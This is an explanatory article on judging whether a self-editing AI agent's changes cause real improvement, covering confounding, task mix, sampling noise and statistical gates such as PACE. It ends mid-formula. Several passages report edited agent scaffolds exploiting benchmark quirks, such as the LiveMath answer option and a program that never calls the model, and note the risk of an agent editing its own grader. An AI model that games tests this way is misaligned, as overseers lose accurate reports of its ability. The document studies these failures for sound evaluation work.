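# Judging whether an AI agent's change to itself caused an improvement

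## What it means for a self-edit to cause an improvement

A self-improving AI agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that makes lasting changes to itself based on its own results. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide such an agent into the model's weights and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic that connects the model to its work. Training the weights is slow and expensive, while editing the scaffold is faster and easier to undo.

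A self-edit is a lasting change that the agent makes to either part. Notes that it loses when a task ends do not count, nor do revisions to its answer, which leave the agent itself unchanged. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) similarly requires that the change affect an identifiable component of the agent and that later work reuse it.

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its agent edits its own code, and a coding benchmark (a fixed set of automatically graded tasks) then measures the new version. Unlike a proof that the edit helps, the test establishes only what the new version scored, so we must still infer whether the edit caused that score.

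### The loop: propose, test, keep or discard

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example of the loop, a system called AHE. It starts with a minimal agent whose only tool runs shell commands. In each round, this agent attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, at least twice each. A second agent reads the records and writes up why attempts failed or succeeded. A third agent then edits the first agent's files, which are of seven kinds: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), skills, settings for sub-agents, and long-term memory. For each edit, the third agent records which tasks it expects the edit to fix and which the edit might break. The next round runs the edited agent on the same tasks, and the system reverts edits that the results do not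 support.

After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the average success rate per attempt had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. The surviving edits were twelve lessons in memory about awkward cases, a shell tool that had grown to 1,364 lines, a hook that forces one last check before the agent finishes, and 79 lines of general instructions in the prompt.

In a self-editing loop, the incumbent is the version in use, the candidate is the edited version that might replace it, and the gate is the rule that decides between them. Gates vary widely. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, has no single incumbent and keeps every version that can still edit code, even those that score worse than their parents, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later. Over 80 iterations, its best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%.

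### The causal effect of an edit

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, writes an agent's expected performance as P(s, b, D, E). The state of the agent is s, its budget for doing the tasks is b, the distribution that the tasks come from is D, and E is any outside support, such as a teacher model that it may consult. The score runs from 0 to 1 and averages over the luck of which task comes up and over the randomness of the agent and its environment. Lu's notation leaves the grader implicit. Graders can change too, so the grader deserves a letter of its own, G. The causal effect of a self-edit is then:

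effect = P(candidate, b, D, E, G) − P(incumbent, b, D, E, G)

Only the first entry differs between the two terms. Holding the others fixed is hard because many edits change them too. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine discovered an edit that makes the agent attempt a task several times and uses another model to pick the best attempt. Some of the resulting gain may come from the extra compute. For this reason, *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) also compares self-improving systems at equal token counts, including the tokens used to produce and test the edits. The protocol in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) fixes the base model, the tools, the size of the memory and the number of update attempts.

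The measured benefit of an edit can also depend on outside support. An agent in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) acquired three successive edits: an instruction to read the existing code first, a plan with a self-audit, and a loop that runs the task's tests and repairs the solution up to five times. The loop helps only if the agent is allowed to run those tests. If only the edited agent has that access, comparing it with the previous version measures the combined effect of the edit and the access.

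The effect also depends on which incumbent the candidate is compared with. Holland (1986) made the point in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that a cause has an effect only relative to some other cause, which may be leaving things as they are. When AHE's developers added single components to the starting agent, memory alone raised the score by 5.6 points, tools by 3.3 and middleware by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete agent gained only 7.3. The developers attribute the shortfall to overlap between components, several of which push the agent towards the same final checks and so use up its turns on repeats. The memory edit that added 5.6 points to the bare agent might therefore add much less to an agent that already double-checks its work.

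### Three claims that sound alike

To say that an edit helped is to make a claim about the difference defined above. It is not enough that the agent got better between two dates, since that can happen for reasons unrelated to the edit. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Earlier researchers had reported that a memory system called ReasoningBank raised an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 web-browsing tasks. Ye and colleagues ran an agent with no memory on the newer GPT-5-mini and got 55.3%. Someone who replaced the model and switched on the memory in the same month would see a better agent but could not tell what the memory had contributed. Lu makes the general point that a stronger final agent does not show which part of the process made it stronger.

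An agent's own account of its edits is a limited guide to their effects. AHE's editing agent predicted which tasks each round of edits would fix, and about a third of those predictions came true, roughly five times the rate of random guessing. But it predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Claiming that an edit will help elsewhere changes D. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on self-improvement in robotics, requires for such claims that the retained change be in use on the new tasks and contribute to performance there. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), by Lin, Liu and colleagues, a different team from AHE's, tested whether improvements carry over in simulated trading tasks. It compared each self-improving agent with one that never updates, and also switched off what the self-improving agent had learned to see whether its score fell.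 All five methods that write and revise skills beat the non-updating agent on new tasks similar to those they had learned from. But three of the five did worse than the non-updating agent when the researchers changed how the agent saw the market or which opponents it traded against.

The evidence that AHE's edits transfer is mixed. Its edited scaffold raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 2.3 to 10.1 points with every other model its developers tried. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked portion of SWE-bench, it scored 75.6% against 75.2% for the starting agent, a difference of about two tasks. It also used 12% fewer tokens, which is better evidence of transfer on that benchmark than the score.

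For agents that learn as they go, D includes even the order of the tasks. Ye and colleagues found that ReasoningBank raised scores on the WebArena browsing benchmark by 1.5 points with the tasks in their usual order, but lowered them by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled.

### The outcome that nobody sees

In an invented example, an agent in live use solves 400 of 1,000 tasks, then edits itself, and the edited version solves 540 of the next 1,000. The success rate rises 14 points, from 40% to 54%, and the risk ratio (the edited version's rate divided by the original's) is 0.54 / 0.40 = 1.35.

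Whether the edit caused any of this depends on how many of the second thousand tasks the old version would have solved, which the log doesn't record. If it would have solved 400, the edit raised the success rate on those tasks by 14 percentage points. If 540, the edit had no effect on the rate, and if 600, the edit lowered it.

Each task u has two potential outcomes, Y₁(u) if the candidate (the edited agent) handles it and Y₀(u) if the incumbent (the unedited agent) does. The edit's effect on that task is Y₁(u) − Y₀(u). On a live task, we can observe only one of these outcomes, because once one version has answered the customer or repaired the bug, the other can't attempt the task in its original form. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

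Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that a situation can be repeated exactly, as people do when they flick a switch off and on and conclude that it controls the light. A benchmark comes close to this because an evaluator can reset the environment and give both versions of the agent the same task, but a language model's randomness means that each run shows only one of the results a version could produce. The other way is to estimate the average effect over many tasks instead of the effect on a single one.

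For live tasks the average is the practical target, and a little algebra shows what stands between it and the raw comparison. Write C for the tasks that the candidate handled and I for those that the incumbent handled. Adding and subtracting the same unseen quantity gives:

E(Y₁ | C) − E(Y₀ | I) = [E(Y₁ | C) − E(Y₀ | C)] + [E(Y₀ | C) − E(Y₀ | I)]

The left side is the observed difference, 14 points in the example. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the edit on the tasks that the candidate handled. The second bracket is the candidate's head start, which is how much better the incumbent would have done on the candidate's tasks than it did on its own.

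Randomisation removes the head start on average. If a coin toss decides which version takes each incoming task, the task can't influence the choice, so both versions draw from the same pool and the expected value of the second bracket is zero. In any one trial, the candidate may still get a few more easy tasks than its share by chance, but such imbalances shrink as the number of tasks grows.

The argument assumes that the version handling one task does not affect the outcome of another. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) notes that potential-outcomes notation presupposes this. Agents with memory can easily violate the assumption. If both versions write to one shared memory, the candidate's notes from the morning change the incumbent's results in the afternoon, even when a coin toss decides which version handles each task.

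### Confounders and the other rival explanations

When versions aren't assigned at random, which one runs usually depends on the date, with the incumbent running before the edit and the candidate after it. A confounder distorts the comparison by influencing both which version is observed and how well it scores. For example, task difficulty is a confounder if hard tasks happened to arrive mostly before the edit.

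Under an older textbook definition, a confounder is any variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser explain that this is too loose, because adjusting for some of these variables creates bias where there was none. They propose that a confounder is a variable, fixed before the treatment, that belongs to some smallest sufficient set for adjustment, meaning a set that removes the confounding as a whole but fails to if any member is missing. The requirement that the variable be fixed before the treatment is important for agents. The number of tool calls in a run is associated with both the version and the score, but the edit itself may have changed it, so adjusting for it can remove part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

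The epidemiologist Miguel Hernan distinguishes three systematic biases, which come from confounding, selection and measurement. His textbook with James Robins, *Causal Inference* (2024), covers random variability in a separate chapter. A log that left out crashed runs, for example, would introduce selection bias. AHE guards against this by counting aborted and timed-out attempts as failures. Confounding, measurement bias and random variability correspond to the main rival explanations for a higher score after a self-edit.

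The first rival explanation is task mix, the proportions of tasks of each difficulty and kind that a version happens to face. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of their agent without memory as it went through two sets of benchmark tasks in the standard order. The rate began around 75% and fell below 40% after about task 150, although the agent had not changed. An edit at the halfway point would have seemed very harmful, or very helpful if the tasks had run in reverse order.

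Sampling noise would remain even if the mix were identical. That same agent's best and worst scores differed by 4.4 points across three identical runs on 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab. With ReasoningBank switched on, the gap was 7.8 points, because early luck shapes what the agent writes into memory, which then affects later tasks.

Evaluator drift is a change over time in how the grader, test harness or scoring rule judges the same output. It is a measurement fault that can occur even when the tasks and the agent have not changed. Ye and colleagues encountered a mild form of it in a benchmark of customer-management software, where they had to discard tasks that recent website updates had made invalid. If they had kept those tasks, a later version of the agent could have been marked down for work that previously passed. The danger is more obvious when an agent can edit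 its own grader, so AHE gives its editing agent read-only access to the grader and the model settings.

These explanations call for different remedies. Running more tasks reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct a skewed task mix or a change in the grader. Randomly assigning each task to a version balances the mix, but it doesn't correct scores already given by an older grader, so both versions' outputs have to be regraded with the same grader. In the invented example, collecting another 10,000 tasks under each version in the same way would make the estimated ratio of 1.35 more precise but wouldn't show whether the edit caused it.

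## How a changing task mix creates or hides gains

In the invented example, the success rate can rise from 40% to 54% even if the edit does nothing. Suppose that both versions solve 75% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, and that only the number of each kind changes:

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 225 of 300 (75%) | 175 of 700 (25%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
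| Candidate | 435 of 580 (75%) | 105 of 420 (25%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |

The share of easy tasks rose by 28 percentage points, and both versions' success rates are 50 points higher on easy tasks than on hard ones, so the overall success rate rose by 0.28 × 50 = 14 points. The easier task mix accounts for the whole gain, since the incumbent would also have solved 54% of the candidate's tasks.

A significance test doesn't solve this problem. The standard error of the difference is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000), or about 0.022, so the gap is about 6.3 standard errors, well above the two that researchers usually require. The test correctly shows that chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but it doesn't rule out a change in the task mix as the cause.

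A changing mix can also hide a real gain. Suppose a different edit raises success by 10 points on both kinds of task, to 85% and 35%, while easy tasks fall from 300 to 100 in every 1,000. The candidate solves 85 easy tasks and 315 hard ones. That is 400 in all, the same total as before, so a gate that checks only the total detects no improvement.

A changing task mix may have hidden some of the improvement in Devin, a commercial coding agent. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project, which its maintainers accept or reject) from Devin and four other agents. Devin's acceptance rate rose from roughly 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while the share of its work that went into new features grew by 9.8 percentage points. Across all five agents, maintainers accepted 66.1% of features, compared with 82.1% of documentation,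 so Pinna and colleagues suggest that Devin may have improved by more than the raw trend shows.

The correction is probably small. Even if all the extra features had replaced documentation, at those average rates the shift would have lowered Devin's acceptance rate by only about 1.6 points. If they replaced bug fixes instead, the shift may have made Devin's task mix easier, because Devin was weak at bug fixes, with 45.6% accepted.

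### Comparing like with like

Stratification means comparing the two versions only within groups of similar tasks. In the table above, the difference is zero among easy tasks and zero among hard ones. To get one figure for the whole workload, an analyst can then standardise, which means averaging the group rates with the same task mix for both versions. *Causal Inference* gives the formula:

standardised success rate of version a = Σₗ E(Y | A = a, L = l) × Pr(L = l)

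Here A is the version, L is the kind of task, and Pr(L = l) is the share of tasks of kind l in the chosen mix. Of the 2,000 tasks in the example, 880 (44%) are easy and 1,120 (56%) are hard. With those weights, both versions score 0.44 × 75% + 0.56 × 25% = 47%, so the apparent gain disappears.

Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer. It weights each task by one divided by the probability that a task of its kind went to the version that handled it. The incumbent handled 300 of the 880 easy tasks, so each of those counts 2.93 times, and 700 of the 1,120 hard tasks, so each of those counts 1.6 times. Its 225 easy and 175 hard successes then add up to 940 out of 2,000, or 47%.

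The choice of task mix matters when an edit helps with some tasks and harms others. Suppose an edit raises success on easy tasks from 75% to 85% but lowers it on hard tasks from 25% to 20%. The edit lowers the overall success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the old mix, with 30% easy tasks, but raises it by 3.7 points on the new mix, with 58% easy tasks. Both figures are correct because they use different values of D in the definition of the effect, so the analyst should report the results for each group as well as the average.

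*Causal Inference* lists three conditions for treating such an adjusted difference as a causal effect. The versions must be well defined. Within each group of tasks, the choice of version must not depend on anything else that predicts success. Each version must also have had some chance of receiving tasks from every group. The textbook calls these conditions "often heroic", and logs from self-editing agents can easily violate the last two.

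### Difficulty that nobody measured

A label such as "hard" covers a range of difficulty. Suppose both versions solve 40% of the milder hard tasks and 10% of the severe ones. If the incumbent's hard tasks were half mild and half severe, it solved 25% of them. If 70% of the candidate's hard tasks were mild, it solved 31%. Even after stratifying by difficulty, the analyst finds a six-point gain that the edit didn't cause.

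Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem several times in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*. They examined 33,596 pull requests from the dataset that Pinna and colleagues also used, and asked whether maintainers were more likely to accept an agent's work if it credited a co-author, usually a human. Overall, maintainers accepted 53.8% of co-authored requests and 79.8% of the rest, which makes human involvement look harmful. Within individual agents the result reversed, with acceptance rates for co-authored requests higher by 41.2 percentage points for GitHub Copilot and 33.5 for Devin.

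Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arose because OpenAI's Codex supplied 65% of the requests, had a high acceptance rate and almost never credited a co-author. After the reversal, human help appeared to bring a large benefit. But when Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same project, Devin's advantage shrank to 1.6 points. Copilot's was still 36.2 points, but it fell to 4.8 when they looked only at requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes). Many of Copilot's solo requests had been single-commit drafts.

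The last figure rests on only 38 solo requests from Copilot, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. A human collaborator may also add commits, so holding the number of commits fixed may remove part of the benefit.

### Groups with nothing to compare

Narrower groups leave less room for hidden differences in difficulty, but they contain fewer tasks. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, more than the number of tasks each version handled in the invented example. If one version has no tasks in a group, the standardisation formula lacks a value that the analyst can supply only by assumption.

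Pinna and colleagues had too little data for some comparisons, even with just five agents and twelve types of task. They left out three types because several agents had no pull requests of those types. Among the nine types they kept, the agent Claude Code had no pull requests for the upkeep of automated build and test systems. Its score for documentation, 92.3%, was the highest of any agent but came from only 13 pull requests. The nine types allowed 90 comparisons between pairs of agents. Only 64 had enough data to test, and six of those showed a significant difference after a correction for the number of tests.

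People may also give a more capable agent tasks that they never gave its predecessor. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw a related problem in an experiment on AI coding tools. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. But 30% to 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI.

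Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers from an earlier study and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the missing tasks were those where developers expected AI to help most. Reweighting the listed tasks can't correct for this. A self-edit creates the same problem if users give a better agent work they used to do themselves. The incumbent's log contains no such tasks for comparison, and if they are hard, they lower the candidate's overall success rate.

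### An agent's study of its own lessons

Bob, an autonomous coding agent built on the gptme framework, publishes a log of its attempts to find out which of its lessons work. Each lesson is a short file of advice, such as a reminder to run tests before committing code. The software adds it to Bob's prompt when certain keywords appear, and a grader scores each work session from 0 to 1. Bob's basic method, which it calls leave-one-out analysis, compares the average score of sessions that had a given lesson to the average of those that didn't.

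In the post *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful* (March 2026), Bob applied this method to 577 sessions and found 16 lessons that appeared to do significant harm. Sessions with a lesson on verifying external actions scored 0.128 lower than those without it, a gap of about 6.2 standard errors. Nearly all 16 lessons tend to appear when the agent is reviewing pull requests, repairing failed builds or answering notifications. Such sessions produce less new work and get lower scores with or without the lesson. If Bob had deleted the lessons, it would have lost guidance for some of its hardest work. One lesson did have a real fault. It appeared in 69% of sessions because its keywords matched a list of open pull requests that was always in the prompt.

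In *Do Your Agent's Lessons Actually Help?*, Bob reported that comparing sessions within categories such as code, triage and infrastructure shrank the lessons' apparent harmful effects by 30% to 60%. Unmeasured difficulty probably explains part of the remainder. In *Why Your Recovery Lessons Look Harmful* (2026), Bob observed that some lessons are triggered by error messages. The advice on merge conflicts, for instance, appears only after a conflict. A coding session with a conflict is harder than one without, but both belong to the same category. Some other lessons appear in more than 60% of sessions, and the sessions without them are too different to serve as a comparison.

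One of Bob's lessons, "progress-despite-blockers", advises the agent to look for other useful work when its main tasks are stuck. In mid-March, Bob's *Leave-One-Out Analysis* (2026) ranked it the most helpful lesson, with an average score of 0.352 in sessions that had it and 0.098 in those that didn't, and reported that the top lessons kept their lead within categories. At the end of the month, after 1,353 sessions, *Teaching an AI to Improve Its Own Instructions* (2026) gave the averages as 0.453 and 0.342, but the difference within categories as −0.021. Bob concluded that the lesson tends to fire in sessions that are productive anyway. The post gives no standard error for the −0.021, so the true difference may well be zero.

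Comparing scores within categories may be misleading, because a lesson can change a session's category. Bob's software assigns the category after the session, from the agent's journal entry. *Not All Sessions Are Equal* (2026) gives an average score of 0.567 for strategic work and 0.328 for triage. If "progress-despite-blockers" leads a stuck agent to switch from triage to strategic work, the session's score might rise by about 0.24, but a comparison within categories would not show that gain. Basing categories on the task as it stood before the lesson fired would avoid this problem. *Building Observability for Autonomous Agent Sessions* also describes a fault that had produced wrong categories for weeks. Those errors could change the task mix too, since the agent's task selector uses past categories to recommend what to work on next, according to *When Your Task Selector Fixes Itself* (2026).

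Bob next tried subtracting its category's average from each score and adding back the overall average of 0.373. A score of 0.45 then becomes 0.47 for a code session but 0.256 for a strategic one. However, the category average includes the lesson's own contribution. If a lesson appears in nearly every strategic session and improves them all, the average rises too, and the subtraction removes most of the gain.

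By April the analysis had flagged 23 lessons as harmful. Bob (2026), in *23 Harmful Lessons. Actually 2*, added rules that labelled 21 of them false alarms. Ten of these lessons no longer had files. For the other 11, the label gives a reason to doubt the estimate but doesn't show that the lesson is harmless. One of the two remaining lessons, about checking web changes in a browser, had been among the most helpful in March. The post describes using these rules only on lessons that looked harmful, although the same biases can make a useless lesson look helpful.

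All of this comes from one agent's self-published log, and the agent also wrote the analysis scripts. The log is good evidence that these biases occur in practice, but weak evidence about which lessons work. Bob says the way to find out is to withhold lessons at random. *Do Behavioral Lessons Actually Help?* (2026) describes a cruder test that turned all the lessons on or off together, and the agent passed 7 of 8 scenarios either way. In *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate* (2026), Bob reported three trials on a slightly larger set, with differences of 33, 0 and 0 points between the two conditions.

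### When task order changes the effect

Standardising to a fixed task mix relies on an edit having a definite effect on each kind of task, but when an agent has memory, that effect can depend on which tasks came earlier. Ye and colleagues tested this with two memory systems for web-browsing agents. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into step-by-step procedures and puts them all in the prompt. ReasoningBank draws more general lessons from successes and failures and retrieves only those that seem relevant to the current task.

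The researchers ran each system three times on three benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks, some of which require understanding images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). The main experiments used GPT-5-mini. After each task, the memory system received the benchmark's own verdict instead of a language model's guess about whether the attempt had succeeded. On WebArena and VisualWebArena, the researchers also shuffled the tasks into two other orders. The average success rates, in percent, were:

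| | No memory | Usual order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

The agent without memory treats each task separately, so the order of the tasks doesn't change its expected score. On WebArena, ReasoningBank beat that agent only when the tasks came in their usual order. That order runs roughly from easy to hard, perhaps because the benchmark's creators wrote simple tasks first.

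That gain is less certain than the losses in the shuffled orders. If memory made no difference, a gap of at least 1.5 points would arise by chance about 23% of the time. With six runs instead of three, the estimated gain was 1.4 points and that probability fell to 7%, still above the usual 5% threshold. On WebArena, ReasoningBank also did worse than no memory in the first shuffled order with other models. It scored 37.0% against 40.6% on GPT-OSS-120B, and 48.0% against 49.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

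Order doesn't always matter this much. ReasoningBank did slightly better on VisualWebArena when the tasks were shuffled. *EASE* (2026), which describes an agent that builds and maintains a library of skills, tested six orders of the same 120 simulated household tasks. Success ranged from 54.2% to 57.5%, a difference of four tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

When Ye and colleagues read the agents' memories, they found one way early events influence later results. Sometimes a map website failed to load driving directions, and the agent estimated the trip from the straight-line distance instead. If the answer happened to be right, the agent saved the trick as a lesson and used it again. The earlier the lesson entered memory, the more often the agent retrieved it in later tasks. Other lessons recommended programming interfaces the agent couldn't use. Giving the memory system clearer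 instructions, the grading criteria and reports of failed actions raised ReasoningBank's score in the first shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%, but the agent without memory still scored higher, at 54.8%.

The same process can make results less repeatable. Ye and colleagues compared the spread of scores across runs with and without memory, for two memory systems on twelve groups of tasks. The standard deviation was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 cases, and more than 50% higher in 11 of them. The evidence is limited, because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation and both systems share the same baseline. With other models the pattern was less clear. On WebArena's six groups of tasks, each run in the usual order and one shuffled order, ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, on 106 tasks involving a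 Reddit-style forum, the best and worst runs of ReasoningBank with GPT-OSS-120B were 13.2 points apart.

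## Sampling noise and repeated selection among edits

The simplest gate, often called greedy, keeps an edit whenever the candidate scores higher than the incumbent. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task in a 40-task test set, and an edit leaves that chance unchanged. If the gate runs both versions on all 40 tasks, they tie about 9% of the time, and otherwise each is equally likely to score higher. The useless edit therefore passes about 46% of the time. If the agent tries 200 such edits, the gate will accept about 90 of them.

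A larger test set makes these errors smaller but not less frequent. With 4,000 tasks, the two versions hardly ever tie, so the useless edit passes almost half the time. The larger set does make a seriously harmful edit unlikely to pass.

Picking the best of many edits also inflates the winning score. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score on 40 tasks has a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the best of 100 useless edits scores about 70% on average. On new tasks, that edit would average 50%. If the gate keeps 70% as the score to beat, it will reject good edits. An edit that raised the true rate to 60% would score above 70% only about 7% of the time.

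### Edits that fit the test set

An edit can also win because it suits the tasks in the test set. The proposer, the model that writes the edits, usually reads records of earlier failures, so it can add answers or habits that work only on those tasks. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore requires an edit to raise the expected score on the tasks users bring, and a gain on reused test tasks doesn't establish that it does.

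Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured how much of a typical gain comes from this kind of fitting. They ran three systems that rewrite an agent's scaffold, including AHE, in 25 combinations of system, language model and benchmark. In 21 of these, the score rose significantly on the search set, the tasks that guided the edits. They then tested the original agent with as much computing per task as the edited agent used, to measure how much of the gain extra computing could produce. They also tested the edited agent with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%, which leaves at most 32% for improvements that might carry over to other tasks.

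Some of the shortcuts were crude. On LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics, all three systems learned to pick the option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. Such an option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was the right answer every time. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the edited scaffold for the smallest model reached 100% with a 503-line program that never called the model.

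These percentages depend on the judgement of an AI analyst, which identifies the shortcuts, and a human reviewer, who approves the changes that disable them. The analyst may miss some shortcuts, so Ding and colleagues treat 54% as a lower bound. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on the task distribution D. If an agent will only do ALFWorld's household tasks, a program that solves them all is a real improvement.

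Testing on held-out tasks, which the loop never uses to write or choose edits, reveals part of the problem. Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 combinations and less than half as large in eight. In four, the edited agent did worse than the original. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for writing edits, 10 for choosing among them and 34 for the final test. The chosen edits changed the final score by +1.2, 0 and −1.4 points for three models, though 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few points. AHE's developers had measured their 7.3-point gain on the same tasks that guided the edits, so some of it may be overfitting.

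Held-out tasks don't help when they share the quirk. LiveMath's telltale option also appears in its held-out questions. With an edited scaffold, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71.

*HarnessBank* (2026), another system that evolves scaffolds, selects a winner on training tasks and scores it once on sealed tasks. The sealed score is a single comparison, so the number of earlier candidates can't inflate it. All six gains it reports this way are at least 1.96 standard errors. However, if the developers use the sealed result to choose the next edit, the sealed tasks become part of the search set. A loop that makes hundreds of decisions would need a new sealed set for each one, and few developers have that many tasks.

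### PACE: a bet on each edit

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, replaces the greedy rule with a statistical test. The gate gives the incumbent and the candidate the same tasks and discards every tie, meaning a task that both solve or both fail. On each remaining task, w is 1 if only the candidate succeeds and 0 if only the incumbent does. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it on the candidate each time:

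new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

It accepts the edit as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. ZayxShawn sets λ to 0.5 and α to 0.05, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the target is 20. Eight straight wins are enough, because seven bring the wealth to 17.1 and the eighth brings it to 25.6. After one loss the candidate needs ten wins in total, and after two losses it needs eleven.

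The threshold works because a useless edit makes the bet fair at best. If a win and a loss are equally likely, each bet multiplies expected wealth by ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. A gambler who starts with 1, plays only fair bets and stops on reaching 20 therefore has an expected wealth of at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This result is called Ville's inequality.

The limit holds no matter how often the gate checks the wealth. An ordinary p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, lacks this property. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook, gives the example of eight coin tosses that produce seven heads, with the only tail on the third toss. The p-value is 0.035 if the experimenter planned eight tosses, but 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. PACE's wealth after those tosses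 is 1.5⁷ × 0.5 = 8.5 under either plan.

A plan to collect more data can make a p-value wrong even if nobody carries it out. The statistician Peter Grünwald describes a trial of 50 patients whose sponsor would have paid for 30 more if the first results had looked promising enough. The ordinary p-value is wrong even if the trial stops at 50, because the calculation assumes that it would always stop there. Developers also often let results determine when they stop testing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that teams watch a reliability dashboard and release the system when the number looks good enough.

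### Two statistics called the e-value

Statisticians call the final wealth in such a bet an e-value. An e-value of 20 means that a bet against the hypothesis of no improvement returned 20 times its stake. The E-value for unmeasured confounding, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, is unrelated, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* lists the two under "unfortunate name clashes". On that measure, a value of 20 would mean that only a confounder with risk ratios of about 20 with both version and outcome could explain away a result.

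The betting e-value and the E-value also address different objections. More tasks usually raise the betting e-value of an edit that seems to help, because they make chance a less plausible explanation, but they don't raise the E-value of a given risk ratio. Like an ordinary significance test, a betting test on two separate logs can't show that an easier task mix caused the gain.

### What PACE's experiments found

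ZayxShawn tested the gate on three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The main tasks were school mathematics problems. In each round, another model proposed one change to the prompt, and the gate evaluated it on the same 40 problems. An accepted edit counted as a false commit if it did not raise accuracy on a separate pool of 120 problems hidden from the gate, and as harmful if it lowered accuracy on that pool.

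In the first experiment, the prompt started with a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was one large improvement for the gate to find. Over five runs per model, between 30% and 42% of the greedy gate's acceptances were false commits and 10% to 33% were harmful. In every run, PACE accepted the real improvement and nothing else, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations. But an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks made the same decisions, so the experiment supports careful testing in general more than betting.

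The second experiment had no large improvement to find, and the agent's answers varied at random. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false commits. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run on average, but a gate that rejected everything would have done as well here.

Some of the "false" edits may have brought gains too small to detect with only 120 problems in the final pool. ZayxShawn also tried only prompt edits, on small models from one family. The pattern did recur on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

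PACE's main drawback is that it misses small improvements. It accepts an edit only if, at some point in a pass through the 40 test tasks, the edit has at least eight more wins than losses, a lead equal to 20% of the test set. In a version of the first experiment where the real improvement was about 18 points, PACE gained 14 on average, while the greedy gate gained the full 18.

Running more tasks doesn't always solve this. With λ = 0.5, the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks that aren't ties. An edit that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but it has less than a 50% chance of ever being accepted, however many tasks the gate runs. With smaller bets, the gate would detect it but take longer to confirm large gains.

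The 5% limit also applies to each edit separately. If an agent tries 200 useless edits, PACE's guarantee allows ten false commits on average.

### One error budget for a whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Xuening Wu and others proposed in October 2025, limits the chance of making even one false commit in an entire run. In a revised version of that work, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, treat this chance as a budget δ and give each test a share of it. One of their schedules gives test number k the level

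αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

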